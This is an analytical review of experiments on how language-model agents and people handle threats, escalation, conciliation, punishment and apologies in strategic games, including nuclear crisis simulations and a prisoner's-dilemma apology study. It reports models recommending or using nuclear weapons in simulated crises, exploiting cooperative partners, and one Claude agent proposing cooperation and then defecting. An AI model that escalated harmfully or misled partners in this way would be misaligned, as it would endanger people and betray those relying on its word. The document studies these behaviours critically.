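The scoring gave a threatened side little reason to comply. Suppose an opponent carries out a limited nuclear strike, rated 450 on the ladder. A model that responds with the same action keeps its territory because there is no gap between the two sides. If it drops back to full conventional war, rated 100, the 350-point gap makes it lose territory, with a further loss for meeting nuclear weapons with conventional ones. A concession would widen the gap even further. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but winning depended on territory.

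The instructions also encouraged escalation. In the alliance scenario, they told the models that backing down would make allies defect. In the first-strike scenario, they said the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A leader who believes that has no reason to expect the other side to return restraint, so a threat can only confirm that leader's fears. In the regime-survival scenario, the instructions acknowledged the taboo against nuclear weapons but told the models they must consider all options.

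This makes the lack of any concessions less surprising. The results are still meaningful, because the models responded differently to the same incentives. GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games even as it lost territory, and two copies of it kept their conflict limited for 40 turns.

Role-play is harder to rule out. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so Gemini may have been playing the part when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. Gemini also described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2, so the leader's description alone doesn't explain the differences between the models.

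The 21 games were spread over three models and seven scenarios, so most combinations occurred only once or not at all. The 268 nuclear-level actions are not independent tests, because long runs of them come from the same game. No people played the crises, so the results cannot show that language models are harder to deter than people. Even among people, Deutsch's accomplice who used deterrence won less cooperation than the one who only protected himself.

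### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, collected a very large number of answers from models that faced no opponent. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

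In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

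Nuclear use occurred in 95% of games in Payne's simulation, but that figure counts games, while the other study's 1.9% counts choices. An average game had about 31 choices, and a model that used nuclear weapons at random in 1.9% of its choices would do so at least once in about 45% of games of that length. Counting games instead of choices therefore accounts for much of the gap. The rest could come from having an opponent that fights back, from the scoring, or from the models, since only GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

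The benchmark shows how readily models recommend threats, but not whether threats work, because nobody replies to them. Its most useful result for judging the crisis simulation is that all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. If a model often changes its answer to an identical question, one game between two models in one scenario is a poor guide to what would happen in a second game.

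The benchmark also supports the view that the wording of a crisis affects the outcome. The added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response, much as the regime-survival scenario did. With these sentences, three of the eight models chose the nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose the nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese instead of English.

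### Attacking first

A player may attack because it fears being attacked, and threatening such a player can make matters worse. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, reduced this problem to a game with two moves, attack or do nothing. The best outcome for an agent was to attack while the other did nothing. The next best was for neither to attack, then for both to attack, and the worst was to be attacked while doing nothing. The prisoner's dilemma ranks outcomes in the same order, but in this game the first attack ended play, so nobody could retaliate.

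Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, running 20 games per model under each of four conditions. In the basic version, two agents played for an unknown number of periods.

| Condition | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Known length of ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
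| Public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was to avoid the worst outcome, whatever the other agent did. The Sonnet model never attacked in the basic game. Its explanation was that peace could continue and that an attack would give up later benefits for a one-time gain.

Which argument is better depends on whether the benefits of peace added up from period to period. The prompt did not specify this, and it ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Suppose the benefits did add up, with the earlier payoffs and an 80% chance of another period. Attacking a peaceful partner would earn 37 and end the game, while lasting peace would be worth 150. Attacking would then be better only if the chance of being attacked in that period was above 113/130, about 87%. If the ranking instead described a single final result, attacking would always be better.

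The same gap affects the games of known length. The Gemini model reasoned backward from the tenth period and concluded that it should attack at once. This is the textbook argument for an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a defector keeps playing, but in this game an attacker gives up any later payoffs. If payoffs accumulated across periods, a player in the ninth period would earn 37 by attacking a peaceful partner and 47 by waiting and then fighting in the tenth, so peace until the last period could be stable. The models may have applied a familiar argument to a game it did not quite fit.

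A third agent adds another player who might start a war. If every agent had attacked independently and as often as before, the war rate would have risen from 65% to about 71%. The actual rate was ten points higher than that, so the agents also became more likely to attack. The Sonnet model changed the most, with 30% of its three-agent games ending in war.

Messages lowered the war rate by 22.5 percentage points, and Chupilkin credits the signals, promises and informal rules that the agents exchanged. The timing makes that explanation doubtful. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onward, but the entire drop came from first-period wars, which fell from 51 without messages to 33 with them. Something about having a channel or being asked to write a public message must have made the agents less likely to attack before they had read anything. The messages may have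 helped keep the peace afterward, although nearly all games with no war in the first period stayed peaceful without them too.

One GPT-5 agent proposed that neither side attack without announcing it one period ahead. Unlike a threat of punishment, this rule directly addresses the fear of a surprise attack. However, nothing in the game could enforce the rule, because breaking it would end the game.

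### Fines and rewards in groups

In a public goods game, costly punishment lets players retaliate against one person by paying to reduce that person's earnings, instead of withholding contributions from the whole group.

In the earlier four-player example, a lone free rider ended with 22 tokens instead of the 16 it would have had by contributing. Suppose each of the other three can pay 1 token to take 3 from the free rider. If all three do, the free rider ends with 13 and would have done better to contribute, but if only one does, it keeps 19 and still comes out ahead.

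Punishment can benefit the punishers if the game continues. If it leads a free rider to start contributing 10 tokens, each of the other players gains 4 tokens a round, which is more than the 1 token each spent on punishing. But a player who leaves the punishing to others gains the same 4 tokens without spending anything. Researchers call such players second-order free riders because they contribute to the common pot but don't help punish those who don't.

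Between people, punishment often works despite this. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), contributions decline over time when players cannot punish and rise when they can. But in some societies people also punish those who cooperate, especially where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law are weak. Punishment can then fail to deter anyone, because contributing no longer protects a player from it (in the inequality, q has risen toward p).

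In the experiment by Makovi and colleagues, rewards alone and punishments alone both increased cooperation with partners labeled as machines, but only the two together removed the machine penalty. The combination was especially effective with these partners and did little for those labeled as human. If only the payoffs mattered, the same sanctions should have worked equally well under either label. The result is evidence that what people believe about a partner changes how they respond to sanctions, though it doesn't identify the belief.

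Perhaps people doubt that a machine can be meaningfully punished. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, participants did not think that bots wanted to earn money or avoid bans, but they did think that bots were programmed to behave as if they did. People with that view could still see fining a machine as a way to change what it does next.

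It also matters who loses money when a machine is punished. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) ran an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants reciprocated considerably more with a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would. Von Schenk and colleagues also reviewed more than 160 earlier studies, which differed widely in how they handled the machine's earnings and in what they told participants about them. Experiments on punishing machines may therefore disagree partly because a fine took money from a person in some and from nobody in others.

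Dealing with an unfair AI may also make people less willing to punish unfair people. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes earlier experiments that found this effect using a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Those experiments included no fair or neutral algorithm for comparison, so the cause might have been the algorithm's unfairness or just contact with a machine.

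### Bots that punish

If people leave punishing defectors to others, a designer could add bots that always do it. *Simple bots breed social punishment in humans* (2022) examines this idea in a two-stage game. Players first choose whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, then whether to pay to punish their opponent. The bots always cooperate and always punish defectors.

The "humans" in this study are simulated players who tend to copy others, instead of real people, and the results come from a mathematical model of how strategies spread. In that model, bots that cooperated and punished defectors made the simulated players more likely to do the same. Because the bots never changed their behavior, they gave others a steady example to copy. The effect was stronger when players tended to copy the majority, or when the bots held the best-connected positions in a network. Bots that defected,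 or that punished cooperators, reduced cooperation.

In the model, a few committed punishers can be enough to spread punishment if people learn by imitation. The model does not test whether real people would copy a machine that fines their neighbors. People might resent the machine, or conclude that they no longer need to enforce anything themselves. The simulated players have no beliefs about machines, whereas the participants in the experiments by Makovi and colleagues responded to more than the payoffs.

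Cooperation gained in this way can also leave players worse off overall. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) models bots that do not play the game but change the players' payoffs. As the share of bots grew, the simulated players cooperated more but earned less in total, so a designer who measured only the cooperation rate would keep adding bots despite the lower earnings.

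### Penalties that both sides accept

Punishment has produced better results in settings where the parties already share some idea of what they owe each other. A penalty then protects an arrangement that benefits both sides. Each knows what complying means and can expect not to be punished if it complies.

The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues offered to language models met all four conditions for deterrence, because the agents chose the terms, payment was automatic, and players lost nothing if both cooperated. The contracts also raised average payoffs more than any other method in that study. GPT-5.2's messages to people came close to meeting the conditions without enforcement, because they combined a threat with a promise to cooperate, but the model did not always carry out the threat.

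In Payne's crises, by contrast, the two sides had made no agreement, and complying with a threat usually meant losing to the side that made it. GPT-5.2 played in both settings. Its threats won people's cooperation in the repeated game but failed to restrain other models in the open-ended crises. The presence of an agreement is only one possible reason for this difference, because GPT-5.2's opponents, the payoffs and its own follow-through also differed.

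An experiment could isolate that reason by keeping the penalty and payoffs the same and varying only how the penalty was introduced. One side would announce it as a demand in the first condition, and both sides would accept it before play began in the second. A third condition with no penalty would show how often the target would have cooperated anyway.

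## Does conciliation work with an AI, or from one?

Many people take advantage of an AI that cooperates first if it cannot respond, though this was less common in Japan than in the United States. An AI that gave generously but temporarily gave less to people who returned nothing did better than a rule of unrestricted giving. There is hardly any evidence on conciliation between AI agents.

These results concern different strategies. Unconditional kindness can be exploited without penalty, whereas a party using GRIT, the plan of small, announced concessions, keeps the ability to retaliate. The older experiments with people showed this weakness of unconditional kindness but barely tested GRIT. Most of the research on AI also concerns unconditional kindness, or a single kind act with no follow-up.

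### A kind AI facing one person

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people cooperate less with an AI because they distrust it or because they feel free to exploit it. Each participant played a single game for money, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI, and also predicted what the partner would choose.

The clearest test was a trust game with 403 participants. The first player could end the game, which gave both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then share, which gave each of them 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The second player therefore knew, when choosing, that the first player had cooperated.

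Of these second players, 75% shared with a person but only 34% with an AI. They had not expected the AI to be less cooperative. Before learning the first player's choice, 79% expected a person to trust them and 83% expected an AI to.

Karpus and his colleagues also used the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two cooperators earn 100 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns only 50 but leaves the cooperator with nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to beat a machine would defect, while someone who wanted money and expected cooperation would cooperate. In this game, people cooperated about equally with human and AI partners, which suggests that they exploit an AI for gain and not to win.

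In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. The table gives percentages from both studies.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
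| Trust, second player, US | 75 | 34 | 79 | 83 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, US | 49 | 36 | 59 | 52 |
| Chicken, 2021 study | 69 | 56 | 67 | 70 |
| Stag hunt, 2021 study | 86 | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| Trust, second player, Japan | 66 | 56 | 82 | 70 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41 | 42 | 48 | 45 |

The American result in the trust game is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken is weaker, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, both results narrowly miss the 5% significance threshold.

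The claim in the Japanese study's abstract that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan is too strong. Across both games, 61% of the Japanese participants who knew or expected that an AI would cooperate also cooperated, compared with 69% of those with a human partner. That gap could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a sizeable real difference. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States (p = 0.008), though this result depends on the trust game, since the difference between the countries was not significant in the prisoner's dilemma alone.

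In the trust game, the first player can secure 30 points by ending the game, so trusting the second player, a conciliatory first move, is worthwhile only if at least 43% of second players share (30/70). At the American sharing rates, an AI that trusted a person would earn about 24 points on average, less than it would get by ending the game, while a person who did the same would earn about 53. In Japan the AI would earn about 39, so trusting would be the better choice.

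After seeing the outcome, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Americans felt guilty about exploiting a person but not an AI, while Japanese participants felt much the same about both. Among those who had exploited an AI, guilt averaged 0.7 in the United States and 2.5 in Japan. These averages include only people who had defected, so they can't show whether the prospect of guilt kept others from defecting.

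The trust game tests a single act of kindness that the other player could exploit. It does not test GRIT, because the game ended before the AI could respond. The AI was not unconditionally kind either. It cooperated as often as human players had in the same role, and the researchers told participants that it was being developed to respond to outcomes much as people do.

Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the first study, went further in LMU's press release, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, predicting that people will use a robot selfishly once they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what". That is plausible, since Keiffer and Deutsch's subjects exploited a consistently cooperative partner they believed was human, but the AI in the trust game was not unconditionally cooperative. Deroy also warned that self-driving cars would cause traffic jams if nobody let them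 in, but the driving studies described earlier found only a small difference in how people treat self-driving and human-driven cars.

People may also have been less generous because the description of the AI mentioned the points it could earn but no person who would receive them. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people reciprocate more with a machine when someone collects its earnings, so people might show more goodwill toward an AI that openly acts for a customer or a driver.

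### Generosity that the AI can withdraw

An AI can also try to make a whole group more cooperative without taking part in the game. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system to do this by changing the links between people. Such a system gives nothing up, but it can treat defectors leniently, by leaving them linked to cooperators, or harshly, by cutting them off. Cooperators who stay linked to a defector may win the defector over or suffer further losses. More cooperation under such a system is evidence for conciliation only if the system keeps defectors linked to cooperators.

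*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that controlled resources instead of links. Over repeated rounds, it allocated resources to human players, who could return them with interest or keep the proceeds. The researchers trained the planner to maximise the players' total earnings.

The planner learned a generous policy, but its generosity depended on how much was available. It also temporarily gave less to people who had kept the proceeds. Players earned more under this policy than under two simpler rules, unrestricted welfare and conditional cooperation, and they shared the gains roughly equally.

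Of the studies in which an AI is generous to people, this one comes closest to GRIT. The planner was generous, could penalise those who took advantage, and later let them back in. The comparison with unrestricted welfare also suggests that conditional generosity works better than unconditional kindness, but it doesn't show how much the temporary penalties contributed, because the planner also adjusted its giving to the available resources.

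GRIT includes announcing each concession, but the learned policy does not include this step. However, Koster and colleagues used that policy to design a simpler mechanism that they could explain. It performed about as well, and players liked it more.

The planner's aim limits how far the result applies. It worked to increase the players' total earnings, so it had no interests of its own to protect against them. An AI bargaining for a company would, and people might see its generosity as a tactic.

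### Kind bots in a mixed population

If a few bots always cooperate, people who meet them might learn to cooperate too. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, tested this idea in a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma. The simulated people learned only by imitation. Each compared its earnings with those of another player and copied that player's strategy with a probability of

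1/(1 + exp[(own earnings − other's earnings) × k]).

The number k measures how strongly earnings affect imitation. If the other player earned 0.1 more, the chance of copying them is about 50% at k = 0.1 and 73% at k = 10, and copying is almost certain at k = 100.

The bots never changed their strategy. In most simulations they had a 90% tendency to cooperate, so their strategy was close to unconditional kindness. They made up as much as half of the population.

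When imitation was weak, the simulated people copied strategies almost at random. Adding bots then made people more cooperative, because it made cooperation a more common strategy to copy. When imitation was very strong and everyone could meet everyone else, the bots made no difference and defection took over.

Kind bots could even do harm when players stood on a grid and met only their eight nearest neighbors. Without bots, cooperators can survive on a grid by forming clusters in which they mostly help one another. The bots undermined this by continuing to reward the defectors beside them. If a defector earns 1.1 from a cooperating bot and a cooperator earns only 1, the defector's neighbors copy it. The defector can also keep exploiting the bots, because they do not learn.

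The result changed when each player cooperated with some probability and its earnings depended on the move it actually made. The bots then increased cooperation on the grid even under strong imitation, and bots that sometimes defected could do better than perfectly cooperative ones. An occasional defection gave a bot high earnings, which led its neighbors to copy its strategy.

The simulation only weakly supports building an AI that usually cooperates but occasionally defects. In it, a neighbor copied the bot's 90% probability of cooperating, although the bot had earned its high score by defecting. A real person would see only the profitable defection and might copy that instead.

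The model also leaves out most of what makes conciliation work or fail between people. Its players do not remember their partners or know which of them are bots, so they cannot return a favor, resent an injury or treat machines differently. It shows what unconditional kindness does when people only imitate others. If they imitate whatever succeeds, as in the strong version, defectors can benefit most.

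### Calming replies to insults

In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on Reddit from November 2019 to April 2020 to test whether a conciliatory message alone could improve behavior. A program looked for personal insults in new comments, and the researchers randomly assigned the people who had posted them to receive one reply from a bot or none.

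The researchers wrote the 35 possible replies themselves. Some apologised for the tense situation, appreciated the discussion while asking for civility, or suggested a compromise. Others told people to stop, made a joke with a meme, said they wanted to avoid the argument, or tried to soothe everyone. Team members also posted ordinary comments from the bots' accounts, so many recipients probably took the bots for people.

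This was neither GRIT nor unconditional kindness. The bot was a bystander with nothing to concede and no means of retaliation.

In Hemphill and colleagues' study of automated replies to insults, receiving a reply made no significant difference to whether someone posted another insult in the following week. People who got no reply averaged 1.14 insults that week, while people in the seven groups that got one averaged about 1.22. Hemphill and colleagues nonetheless conclude that automated replies can reduce insults and that appreciation works best.

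The favorable result came from a model that accounted for people's earlier behavior. In that model, a reply reduced the number of insults only among people who had often insulted others. The coefficients imply a threshold of about 5% of a person's comments in the previous month, below which the model predicts slightly more insults after a reply. Among frequent insulters, insults did not fall as a share of all comments, and the estimated share rose slightly.

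Appreciation had the same mixed effect. It reduced the predicted number of insults from frequent insulters but increased the number from people who rarely insulted anyone. It also made recipients somewhat more likely to post at least one further insult. Other users gave memes the most approval, yet frequent insulters posted more insults after receiving one, so onlookers' approval is a poor guide to whether a reply will calm its recipient.

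Two features of the experiment make it hard to judge the messages themselves. No group received a neutral reply, so the researchers could not separate the effect of a conciliatory message from that of getting any reply at all. The program also mistook some other comments for insults, so some people must have received a plea for civility without having insulted anyone. In a test set in which half the comments were insults, 12% of the comments it flagged were not. The share of false alarms was probably higher on Reddit as a whole, where insults are presumably rarer.

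### Conciliation between AI agents

Most LLM agents return cooperation in repeated games, which suggests that they would often respond cooperatively to a first concession. But an announced concession in the middle of a conflict is a much more complex signal than repeated cooperation. Too much cooperation can also be dangerous, as OpenAI's more cooperative models did badly among hostile opponents in the tournaments. No model chose a concession in Payne's crisis games, so we can't tell from those games how an opponent would have responded to one.

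The other side also has to recognise a concession as one. Axelrod (2022), in *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, notes that states often cannot see whether an opponent has stood down its cyber forces. He recommends answering the latest attack with a slightly milder one, making clear that the milder response is meant to de-escalate, and sending signals that put the sender at a disadvantage. For instance, a government can accept part of the blame, which makes it harder to rally its own public for more fighting.

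An AI agent could easily follow the first two suggestions. The third is harder because an agent has no public to rally and gives up nothing by sending a polite message. To send a costly signal, it would have to give up something that matters to its goal or to the person it represents. Axelrod bases his advice on historical cases and game theory, so it still needs testing with AI agents.

In *ALSO*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave GRIT to LLM agents as a written instruction. ALSO is an algorithm that chooses a strategy for an agent before each turn of a conversation. It predicts how well each of twelve strategies would do at that point, favors those with the best recent predictions, and adds the chosen strategy's instruction to the agent's character description.

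In deadlock or high tension, the GRIT instruction tells the agent to announce and make a small concession, invite a response without demanding one, and cooperate further if the response is positive. The tit-for-tat instruction includes the usual rule and also tells the agent to make every concession conditional on an equal one in return.

The agents, each with a private goal, held conversations of up to 20 turns in situations that included bargaining and personal disputes. A language model scored them on seven measures, including progress toward the goal and the effect on the relationship. In the hardest scenarios, ALSO raised the overall score from 3.02 to 3.53. The relationship score rose from 1.32 to 2.43 on a scale from −5 to 5, and the score for gaining new information rose by about as much, from 4.37 to 5.47 out of 10. These gains show the benefit of switching among twelve strategies,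 so they are weak evidence about any one of them.

Li and colleagues report results for each strategy in an appendix. The average score was 3.90 with GRIT and 3.92 with tit-for-tat, compared with 3.79 with no strategy. The two best strategies, one based on rational argument and the other on treating disagreement as useful, both averaged 4.00.

These averages are not a fair test. The algorithm decided when to use each strategy, so GRIT and tit-for-tat were used in different conversations, and the partner was usually following strategies of its own. The score also doesn't show whether the partner returned a concession or exploited it.

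The design is particularly unsuited to GRIT because an agent that receives a new instruction every turn may make the first concession and never follow it up. The GRIT instruction also keeps only the agent's ability to retreat if exploited, whereas Osgood wanted the conceding side to remain able to retaliate.

Li and colleagues illustrate GRIT with a dispute between a homeowner and a guest who has outstayed her welcome. Without strategies, the two agents repeated their demands until time ran out. With ALSO, the homeowner offered a short extension, and the guest agreed to look for another place and asked for a couple more weeks. The researchers credit GRIT with the guest's concession, but the instruction printed beside it is to propose arrangements that give each side more of what it values most. That is logrolling, another of the twelve strategies, in which each side gives way on the issues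 it cares about less.

Direct evidence on GRIT between LLM agents is therefore very limited, consisting mainly of one average from 58 cases that was 0.11 points above having no strategy and 0.02 below tit-for-tat. That is too little to tell whether announced concessions lead an AI to cooperate, or whether keeping the ability to retaliate makes those concessions safer.

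## Can a party with a record of defection win back cooperation?

Some recent language models cooperate with a partner that has just exploited them, while others almost never do. GPT-5.5 cooperated nearly every time, usually after an apology and compensation. In larger groups, a defector also has to persuade strangers who know only its reputation to cooperate. Whether they do depends on how bystanders judge those who help a known defector and those who refuse.

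Most of this evidence comes from AI agents dealing with one another. In the human experiments with a reformed sinner, cooperation only partly recovered.

### A single defection

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* tested forgiveness in GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Each player earned 8 points in a round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine.

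GPT-4 finished with 90 points and the program with 10, all from its one defection. If GPT-4 had forgiven the program at once, it would have scored 72 and the program 82. If it had played tit-for-tat, each would have scored 74. Refusing to forgive therefore gave GPT-4 its highest score of the three responses, but the joint total was 100, compared with 154 under immediate forgiveness.

The program never retaliated, so GPT-4 may have been exploiting an easy target rather than holding a grudge. Some evidence supports each explanation. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, including the first. But it did not exploit every easy target, since it cooperated throughout with a program that always cooperated.

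Akata and colleagues point out that permanent defection is the equilibrium when both players know the game will last ten rounds. GPT-4 does not seem to have defected for that reason, since the same reasoning would have had it defect in the first round. In further tests, it did not change its play in the last round or when the continuation probability varied. Its moves look more like grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game.

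Researchers changed the names and order of the options, the story and the length of the game, but GPT-4 still didn't resume cooperating after a defection, except in two versions that paid in coins. It did start cooperating again when they told it that players sometimes make mistakes. They took the idea from an experiment in which the same information made people more forgiving. A defection that might be an accident is weaker evidence of what the partner will do next.

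Other models of that period were much milder. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 rarely defected first against opponents that moved at random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, describes Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as especially forgiving when the opponent defected only occasionally.

Among newer models, GPT-5.2 stopped punishing its human partners' defections after 2.4 rounds on average. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports more lasting punishment. The researchers scripted a history in which two named members of an agent's own group targeted it while the rest of the group went along. The agent later divided ten points between one of the offenders and an uninvolved member of another group. With 14 of the 15 models, the agent gave the offender about zero points.

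The agent lost nothing by holding the earlier defection against the other party, because it would not have received the points either way. Refusing to cooperate with a former defector usually means giving up future gains, so this experiment probably overstates how long the models would keep refusing in a repeated game.

### Apologies between AI agents

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models a chance to repair a relationship. They paired each model with a copy of itself and told both copies how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise and could write a message of up to 30 words. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both copies chose whether to cooperate in one final round. The copies had not made the earlier moves themselves, so any apology was for an act that the prompt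 attributed to them.

The game used penalties instead of earnings. In the standard version, each agent received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received none and the other received 10. Two other versions raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8, and one of these also raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5. The researchers ran 8,640 trials between August and October 2026.

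GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Claude Opus 4.8 was less consistent. When it knew nothing about earlier rounds, it apologised in about 57% of trials after exploiting its partner and in 20% after its partner had exploited it. Under the same conditions, Mistral Large 3 apologised every time in both situations, so its apologies did not indicate who was at fault.

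In most trials, the agents also learned what had happened one round earlier and who had apologised. Claude tended to return apologies. After exploiting its partner, it apologised in about 70% of trials when both agents had apologised the round before, but in 23% when only Claude had.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking over some of the partner's penalty points. The table covers trials in which one agent had exploited the other and then apologised. The figures for apologies alone come from the first experiment, which did not allow compensation.

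| Model | Apology alone: offender cooperated | Apology alone: victim cooperated | Offender paid compensation | Average payment | After payment: offender cooperated | After payment: victim cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 trials | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 trials | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 trials | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
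| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 trials | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, offenders who apologized reliably went on to cooperate, but their victims often defected anyway. Each trial had only one further move, so the victim's defection could be a single act of retaliation or part of a lasting grudge.

The Gemini trials allow the best comparison between apologies with and without compensation, because Gemini paid in some trials and not in others. The offender cooperated in all 30 trials. The victim cooperated in all eight trials with a payment but in only four of the 22 without one, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Gemini chose when to pay, so something else about those trials, such as the wording of the messages, could have contributed.

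With Claude, both agents cooperated in three of the 14 trials with compensation and nine of the 16 without. The two moves had neutral labels, and the messages suggest that Claude sometimes confused them. Option A meant defection, but in one trial Claude apologised, took on two penalty points, proposed that both agents choose Option A so that both would do better, and then chose it. In another 13 trials, Claude apologised although it had cooperated in the previous round, and all 13 ended in mutual defection.

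Ufeoshi and colleagues do not rule out that such messages were attempts at persuasion. Confusion seems more likely in most of the exchanges they print, because an agent trying to trick its partner would recommend cooperation and then defect. These agents recommended defection and did what they had proposed. In at least one exchange, however, Claude proposed cooperation, then defected while its partner cooperated.

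Mistral's apologies were the least useful. In the second experiment, after its partner had exploited it, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials, wrote about rebuilding trust, and defected. When Mistral was the offender, it always paid compensation, but the victim cooperated only once.

Ufeoshi and colleagues conclude that larger payments were not consistently associated with more mutual cooperation. In their averages, the models that paid more did achieve more mutual cooperation, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini tied at 100%. But four models, each facing only copies of itself, are too few to show that payment size mattered.

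The second experiment is also the closest of these studies to a newer version of the GPT-4 test. The exploited agent defected on its next move in 59 of 60 trials with Mistral, 39 with Gemini, 28 with Claude and two with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was therefore far more forgiving than GPT-4 had been, but it also had more reason to forgive, because its partner nearly always apologised and paid, while GPT-4's partner could not send messages.

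Cooperation was easier to restore after both agents had defected. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised, and both agents then cooperated in nearly every trial without any compensation. Compensation may have been unnecessary because neither agent had gained an advantage over the other. Mistral again behaved differently, cooperating in 49% of trials after apologising for a mutual defection and in 94% when it had not apologised.

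A better earlier record helped even Mistral. In the first experiment, when Mistral had no information about earlier rounds and its partner had just exploited it, all 30 trials ended in mutual defection, although both agents apologised. When Mistral had information about one earlier round, mutual cooperation followed in 103 of 480 trials. In almost all of those 103, both agents had cooperated in the earlier round. Only a quarter of the 480 trials had that history, so mutual cooperation resumed in most of the trials that did.

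### Apologies to people

These results provide little evidence about whether a person would forgive an AI that apologised after defecting. The research on people that Ufeoshi and colleagues cite concerns failures and errors. Kim and Song, for example, found that an apology's effect depended on how the agent presented it and on whom or what the agent blamed for the failure. Turel and Cui compared apologies from an AI and from a person after errors. *AI Apology* (2024), a critical review, also cites experiments on artificial teammates that explain themselves or express regret.

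A wrong answer makes a user doubt the system's ability to do better, while a defection raises doubt about its willingness. Explaining the fault may not resolve that second doubt.

Compensation might help win back cooperation, since people consider apologies more sincere when they cost the apologizer more, according to research by Ohtsubo and Watanabe that Ufeoshi and colleagues cite. But it is less clear what a payment costs an AI. Von Schenk found that people reciprocate more when a person receives a machine's earnings, so compensation may be more convincing if it visibly comes from the company or person the AI represents, though this remains untested.

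### Is it wrong to refuse a defector?

A defection also affects those who only witness it. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents identified less with their own group after watching others target one of its members. The drop was about half as large as the victim's. In a large population, where the same two parties seldom meet twice, witnesses' opinions can matter more than the victim's.

Suppose Ben has refused to help a neighbor who did nothing wrong, and everyone knows it. Ben now asks Ana for help, which would take her a little effort and benefit him a lot. Onlookers will judge what Ana does, and their judgment will affect whether others help her later. If she refuses, has she done something wrong?

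Researchers of indirect reciprocity have studied several rules for answering this question. Under all four rules in the table, helping someone with a good reputation counts as good and refusing counts as bad. The rules differ only on how to treat someone like Ben.

| Rule | Ana helps Ben | Ana refuses to help Ben | Cooperation in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
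| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

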